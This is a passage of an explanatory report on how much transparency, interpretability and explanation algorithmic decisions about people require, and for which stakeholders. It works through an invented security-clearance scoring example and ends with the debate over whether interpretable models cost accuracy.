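# How much transparency and interpretability an algorithmic decision about a person requires, and for whom

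## Decisions, models and the people who ask for reasons

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a model's output determines or materially influences, even if a human signs it. The model is a rule that turns recorded facts about the person into a number or category. Lenders use these models to set loan terms, employers use them to filter job applicants, and American judges consult them on bail. The US military has studied using them in promotion and retention decisions.

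*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem of explaining AI decisions to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which imitated a specialist's reasoning with written-out rules. Developers needed explanations to test these programs, and users needed them before they would trust the advice. The programs could print a trace of their steps, but developers found it hard to interpret, and the specialists who used the programs did not recognise the steps as reasoning. Neural networks do not produce even that kind of trace, and the people who ask for explanations still want different things from them.

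### From a score to a consequence

The following example is invented. A government agency scores its cleared staff, meaning people it has vetted for access to secret material, for signs of security risk. It adds up points:

| Entry on file | Points |
|---|---|
| Unresolved debt | 3 |
| Undisclosed foreign travel | 3 |
| Access to records outside assigned duties | 4 |
| Recent security infraction | 2 |
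| Notice of resignation | 1 |

The system sends any case with a total of 6 or more to a human reviewer. Employee J has an unresolved debt and has opened records outside J's assigned duties. J's total is 3 + 4 = 7, so the system flags J.

Before the points were added up, someone decided that J's debt counted as unresolved and that those records lay outside J's duties, and someone entered both facts in a database. Mistakes at this stage carry through to the score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. If clerks mistype 1% of the inputs, she points out, more than half of the questionnaires will contain an error (about 73%, if the errors are independent). At the same rate, a five-entry table would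 have an error in about one file in twenty.

The model is the table plus the instruction to add. In symbols, S = 3d + 3t + 4a + 2i + r, where each letter is 1 if the entry is on file and 0 if it is not. The agency's security officers might have chosen those weights, or an algorithm might have learned them from old cases. As Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues (2023) explain in *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management*, a study for the US Department of Defense, a learning algorithm finds patterns that link inputs to outcomes in past records, then applies them to people whose outcomes are not yet known. The simplest case, a linear model, multiplies each input by its estimated impact and adds the products. J's table has that form. More complex models let inputs interact, so that debt might matter only alongside travel, which makes the effect of any single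 input harder to state.

J's score of 7 is not a probability, so it does not mean that J is "70% risky". The threshold that turns the score into an action is a policy choice. If the agency had set it at 8, no reviewer would have opened J's file. Agencies may well base such thresholds partly on how many cases their reviewers can handle, which has nothing to do with J.

Gelder and colleagues separate autonomous systems, which act or choose by themselves, from algorithmically assisted decision making, where the computer condenses information and a person decides. Most personnel work is of the assisted kind. Since 2013, for instance, Defense Department policy has explicitly let promotion boards consider automated summaries of an officer's record. But Gelder and colleagues also warn that some human deciders could in effect abdicate by accepting the output uncritically. A reviewer who confirms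 every flag adds only a signature, so the definition at the top of this section disregards whether a person signed.

Finally, the reviewer might close J's case in ten minutes, or J might lose access to classified systems and with it the job. The points table does not determine which of these happens, so a full account of what happened to J has to cover the agency's rules and the reviewer's reasons as well as the arithmetic.

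### Transparency, interpretability, explanation

This field still has no settled vocabulary. Zhong (2026), in the review and framework paper *GFGE*, finds three rival positions: that interpretable models explain themselves, that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and that the two words mean the same thing. Preece and colleagues report that witnesses to a UK select committee sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and that the committee chose "intelligibility" instead.

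In this report, transparency means making information available about a system's existence, purpose, data, logic, performance and use. A model is interpretable if a person can directly follow its whole path from inputs to output. An explanation is an account, given to somebody, of why a model produced its output. The recipient matters because, as Zhong notes, they may understand the account differently from how its author meant it.

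A model can have either transparency or interpretability without the other. If the agency published all ten million of a model's learned weights, the public still would not understand how it reached its decisions. If the agency kept J's five-line table secret, J could not read it, even though the table is easy to understand. Rudin uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that is proprietary. This report calls both opaque models. *How the machine thinks*, an article on classification and ranking systems such as credit scoring, also lists technical illiteracy as a source of opacity, along with deliberate secrecy and the character and scale of machine learning itself. The source matters because disclosure ends secrecy but does little to make ten million weights understandable.

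### Which explanation, and of what

Specialists call an explanation of J's score local and an explanation of the scoring system global. J's local explanation is "debt 3, records access 4, total 7, threshold 6". The global one is the table and what the agency knows about how it behaves across all its staff. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (explainable AI), Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) assign global methods mainly to developers and to validators such as auditors, and local ones to the people who use an output or are affected by it. That is a reasonable default, but J could easily need more than a local explanation. It is enough for arguing that the agency got the debt wrong, but J needs the table to argue that debt should count for less than undisclosed foreign travel.

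A separate question is whether a person can read the model as it stands. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the strictest test, simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. The agency's table passes easily, and a patient reader can work out its behaviour completely. Of the 32 possible combinations of entries, 20 reach the threshold. No single entry is enough to flag someone, any three are, and so are four of the ten possible pairs: debt with travel, debt with records access, travel with records access, and records access with an infraction. J has one of these four pairs.

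Few models in use are that small. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one is as hard to follow as a neural network, and a compact network might even be easier. He also warns that individual weights can mislead. The association between vaccination and flu risk, for example, can come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "ill-defined", a decade after Lipton made the same complaint. Even a perfectly readable model gives only limited reasons. J's table shows that records access adds 4 points, but it can't show whether people who open the wrong records are in fact more likely to leak secrets.

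When nobody can follow the model, the usual recourse is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the output. The account might be a simpler stand-in model, a list of the inputs that mattered most, a similar past case, or a paragraph of text. Lipton describes such explanations as addressing "what else can the model tell me?", as opposed to how the model works. They can be useful, but they can also be wrong about the model in a way that a readable model's own arithmetic cannot be.

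In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process) and its plausibility (how convincing people find it). They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who mistakes a convincing explanation of a reoffending score for an accurate one. The judge cannot catch the error by reading carefully, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when developers advertise a model as inherently interpretable, that claim also has to be tested.

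Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because highlighted punctuation would reveal the model's errors, but every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its output.

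In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately built a bail model that used race and gender and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates, the reverse of what their participants, students at a law school, had said a bail model should do. They showed each of 41 students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it. Of those who saw the model, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to deploy it. Of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender and mentioned jail terms and missed court dates, 88% said they would. That explanation agreed with the model's predictions 98.2% of the time. Each group had only around ten people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap is very large.

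An explanation can match 98.2% of a model's outputs and still misdescribe the model, because inputs can be correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani measure fidelity as 1 − L, where L is the average disagreement between the explanation's predictions and the model's. If two inputs always move together, an explanation that uses one will agree perfectly with a model that uses the other. Suppose every employee with an unresolved debt worked in the agency's northern office, and nobody else did. An explanation that gave 3 points for "northern office" would reproduce every flag but be wrong about why J got one. Rudin makes the same point with race and COMPAS, where a rule that names race could mimic a model that uses only age and criminal history. Agreement with outputs is therefore weaker than fidelity proper, which means matching what the model actually computes. Testing for fidelity proper is a separate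 technical subject.

Language models make the issue more pressing because they can write fluent justifications for anything. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers judged 57.3% of them to be correct. Adding an argument in the answer's favour raised the figure to 66.0%. The paper concludes that such explanations are persuasive but not informative, which seems slightly stronger than its data support. The argument did help people somewhat, since acceptance of right answers rose from 60.9% to 75.0%, while acceptance of wrong ones rose less, from roughly 53% to 58% (calculated from the published rates). When people saw arguments both for and against the answer, 60.4% of their judgments were right,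 compared with 53.8% when they saw the answer alone. Each condition had only 25 people, and results from exam problems may not carry over to personnel decisions.

### Four people look at J's case

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying to whom. They listed six roles: creators, who build or own the system; operators, who feed it inputs and receive its outputs; executors, who make the decision; decision-subjects, whom the decision affects; data-subjects, whose records trained the model; and examiners, who audit or investigate it. One person may fill several roles, and the researchers did not fully agree on whether a patient choosing a treatment counts as an executor.

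Preece and colleagues, from the same research group, later proposed another list: developers, theorists, ethicists and users. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, studied industry practice and identified the roles of model builder, breaker and consumer. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that such lists are too coarse, treat roles as fairly static, and confuse what people know with what they need. For example, an auditor with modest technical skill may still want the detail about individual decisions that the lists reserve for engineers.

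The objection is fair, and one way to meet it is to define each party by the question it has to answer. Four parties are enough for decisions about people. The operator, who combines Tomsett's operators and executors, receives the output and acts on it. The affected person is Tomsett's decision-subject. Tomsett's examiners do two different jobs, so they are split into the auditor, who tests the system, and the oversight body (a regulator, inspector, legislature or court), which rules on whether and how anyone may use it.

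J's reviewer is the operator, who must decide whether to rely on the flag. A score of 7 is nearly useless for that on its own. The reviewer would ask which entries produced the total, how old they are, and how far J was over the threshold, which was one point. The table's omissions are a more awkward problem. J may have opened those records with a supervisor's permission while covering for a sick colleague, and the table has no entry for permission. Rudin reports that COMPAS similarly doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider that themselves, and that many of them may not know this.

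To decide whether to contest the flag, J needs to know whether the entries are true and whether fixing one would change the result. Fixing either one would, because J scores 4 without the debt and 3 without the records access, and both scores are below the threshold. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) catalogues such questions as "Why Not" and "How to be That", where "that", for J, is an unflagged employee. J can pay the debt but cannot undo the records access, and can only show that the agency recorded it wrongly or misjudged what J's duties were.

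The auditor is less interested in J's case than in whether the system works as the agency claims. The auditor would ask how many flagged employees turned out to be a real concern, how many real concerns scored under 6, and whether different offices apply "outside assigned duties" in the same way. J's file is one test among many of whether the agency can reproduce a score, in this case a 7, from the data it held on the day. Tomsett and colleagues add that an explanation regenerated later should be identical to the one given at the time, which is difficult if the model keeps changing.

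An inspector or a court could accept every answer so far and still object, because an oversight body has to decide whether the agency should be scoring its staff this way at all. J's 3 + 4 = 7 is correct but close to irrelevant to that decision. The oversight body needs to know whether debt is a fair thing to hold against a cleared employee, whether the law allows it, what happens to people after a flag, and how often reviewers disagree with one. If the reviewers have upheld every flag for two years, the inspector will want to know whether they are actually examining the cases.

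## Working out how much explanation a decision calls for

An agency that scores its staff should ask whether it owes anyone an explanation before it works out how much to give. Explanations take time to produce, and *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) mentions further worries that requiring them could reduce predictive performance or expose trade secrets. If the flag on J is correct, it is not obvious that J has grounds to complain about being told nothing more.

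### The case for a duty to explain

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for identifying poorly performing teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find no one to explain why they had been fired. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses the case to argue for a right to explanation that would bind powerful institutions whether or not they use algorithms. She treats a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would. The burdens it imposes must also be ones that nobody could reasonably reject.

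She has in mind an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to have a say in the rules, adjust one's behaviour to them, and get mistakes corrected. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, because those at the top control goods that the people below them need, and often know little about those people's circumstances. J can't avoid the wrong records without being told which records count as wrong, and can't dispute an entry without knowing that it exists.

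Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people may need an explanation as well as evidence of mistreatment. Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Most applicants with so little evidence would not have known how to interpret it without the employers' reasons for thinking the test relevant.

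She therefore asks for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, which people need in order to object. A causal explanation gives the rule and what people can generally do to satisfy it, which they need in order to plan. Neither has to retrace how the model processed one person's file, which keeps the cost down. She adds that people should have free expert help, much as welfare claimants have had caseworkers.

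This works well when the rule itself is wrong. An Australian welfare system estimated claimants' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigns had publicised the method, recipients could correct their debts without learning how the system had handled their own case. But the agency's points table alone would not help J much, because J disputes the entries on J's file. Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations where correcting mistakes matters more, and losing access to classified work looks like such a case.

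Her estimate of the cost is less convincing for opaque models. She points to techniques that fit a simpler model to the complex one and check that the two produce the same outputs, and she calls such explanations possible and cheap. But an explanation can pass that check and still conceal what the model uses, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment. It would then mislead anyone who relied on it to plan or appeal.

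Even an accurate description of a rule may not show whether the rule is justified. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish inscrutable models, which people cannot understand on inspection, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules are readable but rest on statistical relationships that defy intuition. J's table seems reasonable because most people can imagine why an indebted employee might sell secrets. Suppose a learning algorithm added 3 points for anyone who had changed banks twice. Nobody could tell from reading that rule whether it reflected a real pattern, an accident of the data or a proxy for something the agency shouldn't use.

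Selbst and Barocas argue that laws and technical methods deal almost entirely with inscrutability. Once a rule is disclosed, people judge it by intuition, which identifies obviously good and bad rules but fails on strange ones. They propose documenting how the developers built the model, including the options they rejected and their constraints. If J's agency owes anyone a justification of its weights, it will need that record too.

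### Accuracy and double standards

A decision-maker with a good enough record may not need to explain anything. According to Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, the philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors often cannot explain how their diagnostic methods work, because nobody understands the mechanisms well. In his view, they still meet their duties to patients because they are not obliged to disclose that sort of information. An agency might conclude from this that proven accuracy is all it owes J.

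A clearance agency would find it difficult to prove that its table is accurate, because it has few confirmed cases and may never hear of the leakers it missed. If it knows of ten employees who leaked secrets in the past decade, and its table would have flagged nine of them, the catch rate looks like 90%, but a sample of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. A diagnostic test, by contrast, can be checked against the later illnesses of thousands of patients.

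Grant and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. They repeat Rudin's warning about data errors and add that flexible models can learn chance patterns in past records. One CV-screening tool, for example, learned to favour applicants named Jared. Such patterns are harder to notice in an opaque model. They also imagine a defendant with a long criminal record and a high reoffending score. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his past crimes and that surgeons have removed it. A judge who ignored this testimony would wrong the defendant, however accurate the score was on average. J is in the same position if a supervisor had permitted the records access, and measuring the table's overall accuracy would not reveal that permission.

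Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, still reject a general right. They argue that the most popular versions of it are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at getting people what they want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. That may be correct about rights, but an agency setting requirements only has to know whether its own decisions are among the exceptions, and J's case could well be one. If only J and the supervisor know about the permission, neither has any reason to mention it until somebody tells J what the flag was for.

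Zerilli and colleagues objected in 2019 that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard, because people are opaque too. Grant and colleagues concede that psychological research casts doubt on whether people have reliable access to their own reasons, and that those who do may not report them honestly. They reply that this counts against unaided human judgment as well as opaque models, and that an interpretable model avoids much of the trouble with both. Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, also decline to prefer human-only personnel decisions, because an organisation can audit an algorithm and constrain it to meet equity goals. The sensible response to the charge of a double standard is to ask for the human reviewer's reasons as well as an explanation of how the score was calculated.

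### Consideration as well as explanation

Grant and colleagues doubt that duties of disclosure apply very widely. Employers, for example, arguably have no moral duty to explain their hiring decisions, and Vredenburgh leaves open how much of the labour market her right covers. But a judge who decides bail by flipping a coin wrongs the defendant even if she freely says so. On their account, she owes him due consideration, meaning a way of deciding that responds properly to his moral claims. Some of the duties involved concern finding facts, such as not ignoring evidence in his favour and not using evidence that ought to be off limits. Others concern what to do with the facts. For example, an employer who has promised someone a post has to give the promise weight, and can't easily tell whether an opaque hiring model does.

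Grant and colleagues also argue that some decisions require a person. They imagine software that perfectly reproduces how each juror would have reasoned and voted, so that jurors can go home once selected. The verdicts would be the same and defendants would learn as much as before, but Grant and colleagues think this would be wrong because no fellow citizen would have taken responsibility for the punishment. Readers who care only about outcomes may not share this intuition. It is harder to dispute Grant and colleagues' point that a person who defers to an output without further thought adds no consideration, whether the output comes from a neural network or a five-line table.

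This means more people need an explanation. Vredenburgh's argument supports telling J. The argument from consideration supports telling the reviewer, even if J never asks, because the reviewer can't weigh J's side without knowing what the score left out. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, according to the research group MINT's summary in *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. His argument supports telling an oversight body and, through it, the public.

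### Rating the decision

None of these arguments requires a full account of every decision. Vredenburgh would drop the right to an explanation when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to follow the rules. For high-stakes benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations as long as they leave candidates equally well placed. By that standard, an agency could owe a fuller explanation to an officer whose clearance it withdraws than to one it passes over for promotion, even if the same model scored both.

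Besides the stakes, an agency should rate how much the output influences the decision, how easily the agency could reverse that decision, how many people the system covers, and how likely someone is to catch an error. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) recommends weighing contextual factors of this kind in an impact assessment.

Influence is the easiest to get wrong, because organisations tend to describe it based on their official procedure. It is better to measure it, which the agency could do by giving reviewers some files with the score hidden. If they opened a case on 30% of those files, and on 90% of similar files with the score showing, the score would account for most of the cases opened when it was visible.

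The other ratings affect different parts of the explanation. Reversibility mostly sets the deadline. An agency can offer a refused training place again next year, but a withdrawn clearance may end a career before the appeal is over, so the explanation has to arrive before that happens. Scale mostly affects what the auditor needs, since one reviewer with odd views about debt harms only the people whose files they review, while a bad weight in the table harms everyone it applies to. The chance of catching errors depends on who can notice them. J would spot a false entry at once if the agency disclosed it, but a leaker whom the agency missed will not report the mistake.

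Keeping the five ratings separate preserves differences that a single score would hide. If each were rated from 1 to 5 and the ratings multiplied, a ruinous decision about one person (5 × 1) could tie with a trivial one about everybody (1 × 5), although the first calls for a careful personal explanation and the second for little more than a public notice.

### RAND's advice on stakes and influence

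The US research institution RAND has worked on the same problem for Air Force personnel decisions. Schulker, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management*, define a safe system as one that is accurate, fair and explainable. They recommend testing candidate systems against all three criteria and publishing acceptable limits for different classes of use. RAND's *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management* describes a framework for measuring and improving safety and a trial of it on systems built for officer promotion and developmental education boards. Explainability may require little loss of accuracy there, since Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, found that simple linear models predicted about as well as deep learning.

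The most useful part of the RAND advice is to regulate a decision's stakes and the model's influence together. The Air Force can gradually give a model more influence or move it to weightier decisions. Schulker and colleagues also favour systems that summarise narrative records and leave the judgment to the board, although a summary that omits something can still influence that judgment.

J's agency could use the same points table to choose whom to send on a refresher course about travel reporting, to decide whose file a reviewer opens, or to suspend access automatically. For the refresher course, a general notice that the agency scores its staff would probably be enough. Automatic suspension needs an explanation before it takes effect and a quick way to reach someone who can lift it. Sending files to a reviewer falls between these, but if the reviewers confirm every flag, the effect is the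 same as automatic suspension, only later.

If the agency increases the model's influence by stages, it would have to test again at each stage. While people still check the output, they correct some of its errors, so the system's record looks better than the model's would without them. That correction weakens as the model gains influence. The three criteria also don't specify who must be able to use the explanation. A system could be accurate and fair on average, and explainable to the board, while an officer had no way to correct a false record.

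### Turning a need into a requirement

The agency then has to list the people who must act on an explanation and what each must be able to do. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) recommends starting with the stakeholders when designing transparent systems, and says most laws and strategies lack detail about how technologists should carry them out. Dhar and colleagues rate the people subject to a decision low on both technical and field knowledge. That is a fair default, but J knows more about J's own duties than most people in the building, and a good notice would use that knowledge.

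It helps to list actions, because an item like "J understands the flag" is hard to check. An agency can easily find out whether people in J's position can pick out a wrong entry and send the right evidence to the right office.

Each need then becomes a requirement with a measure, a limit and a deadline, all of which "the system must be explainable" lacks. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), a mathematical treatment of the trade-off between an explanation's complexity and its error, criticizes regulations that demand "full explainability" without specifying an acceptable level of error. The acceptable error for J's table is zero, because the explanation can be the whole calculation. If the model were opaque, the agency would have to choose an acceptable level of error and justify it.

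An auditor also needs a large enough sample to check that the error rate is below a limit. If she recomputes 59 randomly chosen scores and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the scores are wrong, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, she needs to check 299 scores and find no mistakes.

Someone also has to be responsible for meeting each requirement. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini and Smith, 2023) reviews EU, US and UK policies and makes recommendations on how explanations are defined, how feasible and usable they are, and who is accountable for providing them. In J's agency, that could be a named official who has to explain every late notice.

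### Three other schemes

In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance called *Explaining decisions made with AI*. It distinguishes six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The list is useful for checking whether an explanation has left something out. J's "3 + 4 = 7" is only a rationale explanation, and J may find a responsibility explanation more useful, which would identify the person who can review the case. The types describe what to tell people, but an organisation still has to decide how well the recipients must be able to use that information, and by when.

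The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8312) in 2021. Under the first three, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, the intended recipients should be able to understand these explanations, and the explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The fourth, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended and when it has enough confidence in its output. NIST treats understanding and correctness separately, which matches Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. The fourth principle fits J's case, since nobody designed the table for employees with special permission. But the principles give J no way to respond to a flag, and they would not help an inspector decide whether the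 agency should be scoring its staff at all.

A newer proposal, the Explainability Solution Space, puts numbers on the choice of explanation method. It scores each method on three axes, for compliance, users and developers. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, apply it to a bank's fraud detector, having earlier applied it to employee attrition. They give each method marks from 1 to 5 for seven properties and combine them with fixed weights:

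- Compliance = 0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability
- User = 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability
- Developer = 0.5 × fidelity + 0.4 × debuggability + 0.1 × efficiency

Because the fraud detector blocks payments automatically, they raise the compliance score by 15% and the user score by 10%, with a ceiling of 5. They then weight the three axes 40:40:20.

The five methods nearly tie, scoring between 3.52 and 3.90. Rule extraction, which approximates the model with a readable decision tree, is narrowly first. The researchers then divide each method's score by the computation it needs, which amounts to multiplying by its efficiency mark. SHAP, a feature-attribution method, then scores 15.3 and rule extraction 7.8. They recommend SHAP for every payment, counterfactual explanations for disputed or reviewed payments, and rule extraction once a week for compliance. The bank has 200 milliseconds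 to process a payment, whereas J's agency has days, so computing efficiency, which settles the ranking, hardly matters to the agency.

A more serious problem is that fidelity counts only on the developer axis. An explanation could misdescribe the model and still get full marks for compliance and for users, even though a false explanation could do users the most harm. Mestre and colleagues acknowledge that the marks rest on expert judgment, that the weights are first approximations, and that these still need to be tested in user studies. They also admit that one user score covers both fraud analysts and the staff who answer customers; the cardholder has no separate score.

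### Requirements for J's agency

J's agency can borrow from all of these schemes. The stakes are high because J could lose a job and a withdrawn clearance is hard to restore. The table covers the whole cleared workforce. Its influence is formally moderate but may be greater in practice. Those ratings could lead to the following requirements, with illustrative figures.

| Stakeholder | Question | Requirement | Test |
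|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (J's reviewer) | Do these entries justify a case against J? | Before each review starts, show the source and date of every entry, the margin over the threshold, and what the table ignores, such as permission | Plant a false entry or an innocent explanation in 60 practice files; reviewers must find at least 54 |
| Affected person (J) | Is anything here wrong, and what would change the result? | Within 5 working days of the flag, and before any loss of access, give J the entries, points, threshold, reasons for the rules and route for disputing them | Give 60 employees a mock notice with one false entry; at least 54 must identify it and send suitable evidence to the right office |
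| Auditor | Does the table work as the agency claims? | Within 10 working days of a request, supply the inputs, table version, score and outcome for any employee, flagged or not | Recompute 299 random scores with no mismatch; two offices must agree on at least 90 of 100 records when judging what lies "outside assigned duties" |
| Oversight body | Should the agency score its staff this way? | Every year, report the evidence for each entry, what happened to flagged staff, how often reviewers disagreed with a flag, and what they decided when the score was hidden | An outside panel checks the evidence for each entry; the agency has 90 days to fill any gap or drop the entry |

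A reviewer who dismissed every flag would pass the first test, so the practice files must also include sound flags, with their own limit. A result of 54 out of 60 is compatible with a true success rate of only about 80%, so an agency that needs 90% should test more people or set a higher pass mark. An active investigation might justify delaying J's notice, but a named official should have to approve the delay and record the reason.

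The agency would probably fail the reviewer's test today, since nothing prompts the reviewer to ask about permission. It could add that question to the reviewer's screen without changing the score. If reviewers still missed innocent explanations, it could hide the total until they had read the file, or stop using the flag in decisions about access. If it replaced the table with an opaque model, it would also need to limit how far each explanation may depart from what the model computes. That limit would be much harder to test than any in the table.

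## Measuring what an interpretable model costs in accuracy

An opaque model would make most of the agency's requirements harder to test, so the agency should want something in return, presumably better detection. Suppose it has 20,000 cleared staff, of whom 40 each year are real cases, meaning a full investigation would confirm a serious security concern (few of these are leaks). Its reviewers have time for 300 files a year. The points table flags 300 people, including 26 of the real cases. A vendor offers an opaque model that also flags 300 people, including 30 of the real cases.

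On those figures, keeping the readable table loses four cases a year. Researchers have argued for 25 years about whether to expect such a loss.

### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's answer

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and called this the Occam dilemma. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a large decision tree, a branching series of questions, to explain why criminal cases took so long. When one split showed longer delays in a particular district, he overheard a judge say he had known that those people were dragging their feet. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. A random forest combines the votes of perhaps 100 trees, each grown with some randomness. He gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

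His evidence was a comparison of error rates on data that the models had not learned from. These are five of his ten datasets:

| Task | Forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |

In 2018 Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She claimed that complex and simple models usually perform about equally well on properly prepared, structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of past arrests.

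Rudin and Breiman disagree partly about what counts as a simple model. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that his single trees came from CART, a 1984 method that picks splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Current programs can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes. She also counts generalized additive models as interpretable. These have the form f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, so each input has its own curve that a reader can see on a graph. Unlike a linear model, which changes the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age, an additive model can let the risk fall and then level off.

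Rudin also distinguishes noisy problems from non-noisy ones. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is not noisy, because the photograph either contains a chair or doesn't, so a good enough model could label every photograph correctly. Predicting how prisoners will behave after release is noisy, because two prisoners with identical files can behave differently, and no model can tell them apart using those files. She thinks complex models help enormously with non-noisy problems but hardly at all with noisy ones.

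Breiman's figures mostly fit this. The forest barely improved on the tree for diabetes, where both were wrong about a quarter of the time, but it cut the errors on letters by almost three quarters. The glass data fit less well, since the forest was wrong 22% of the time and still beat the tree by eight percentage points. But there were only 214 glass samples, so the errors may have come more from scarce data than from noise.

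J's agency has a noisy problem. Plenty of people have debts and foreign trips, and almost none of them are a security concern.

### Why a simple model is often good enough

Breiman also noticed that many models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same crime. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 possible inputs for a linear model, and he found that many of the resulting models generally come within 1% of the best one's error.

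The formal version starts with a class of models F, such as all points tables with five entries. L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error someone is willing to tolerate. The Rashomon set is then

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

If the best model is wrong about 30% of people and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong about 31% or fewer.

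Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, used this to explain why simple models do so well. They call the fraction of F that lies inside the set the Rashomon ratio. If the ratio is r and F contains n simple models scattered at random, the chance that none of them is in the set is about (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 1% and n = 500, that chance is 0.7%, so at least one simple model is almost certain to be nearly as accurate as the best model of any complexity. With a ratio of only 0.1%, the chance that none of the 500 is in the set rises to about 61%.

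Simple models aren't really scattered at random, and Semenova and colleagues say that this example is artificial. They also prove a more realistic version, which instead requires every complex model to have a simple one close to it. For instance, a linear model with fractional weights is often close to one with whole-number points.

Noise enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced this to how analysts respond to noise. According to Rudin's later summary, noise makes complex models do worse on new data, so the analyst switches to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models perform about equally well.

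A noisy problem is therefore likely to have a good simple model, though a particular dataset may not. As an easy check, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods of different types. If they all perform about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large, and searching it for an interpretable model is probably worth the effort.

If J's agency defines L as the share of all staff whom a model gets wrong, a tolerance of one percentage point is 200 people, five times the number of real cases. A model that never flags anybody is wrong about only 40 people, or 0.2%, so it belongs to the Rashomon set however good the best model is. The agency should instead define L as something like the share of real cases missed when a model flags 300 people. On that measure, the points table misses 35% and the opaque model 25%, so they no longer look equally accurate.

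### Comparisons on decisions about people

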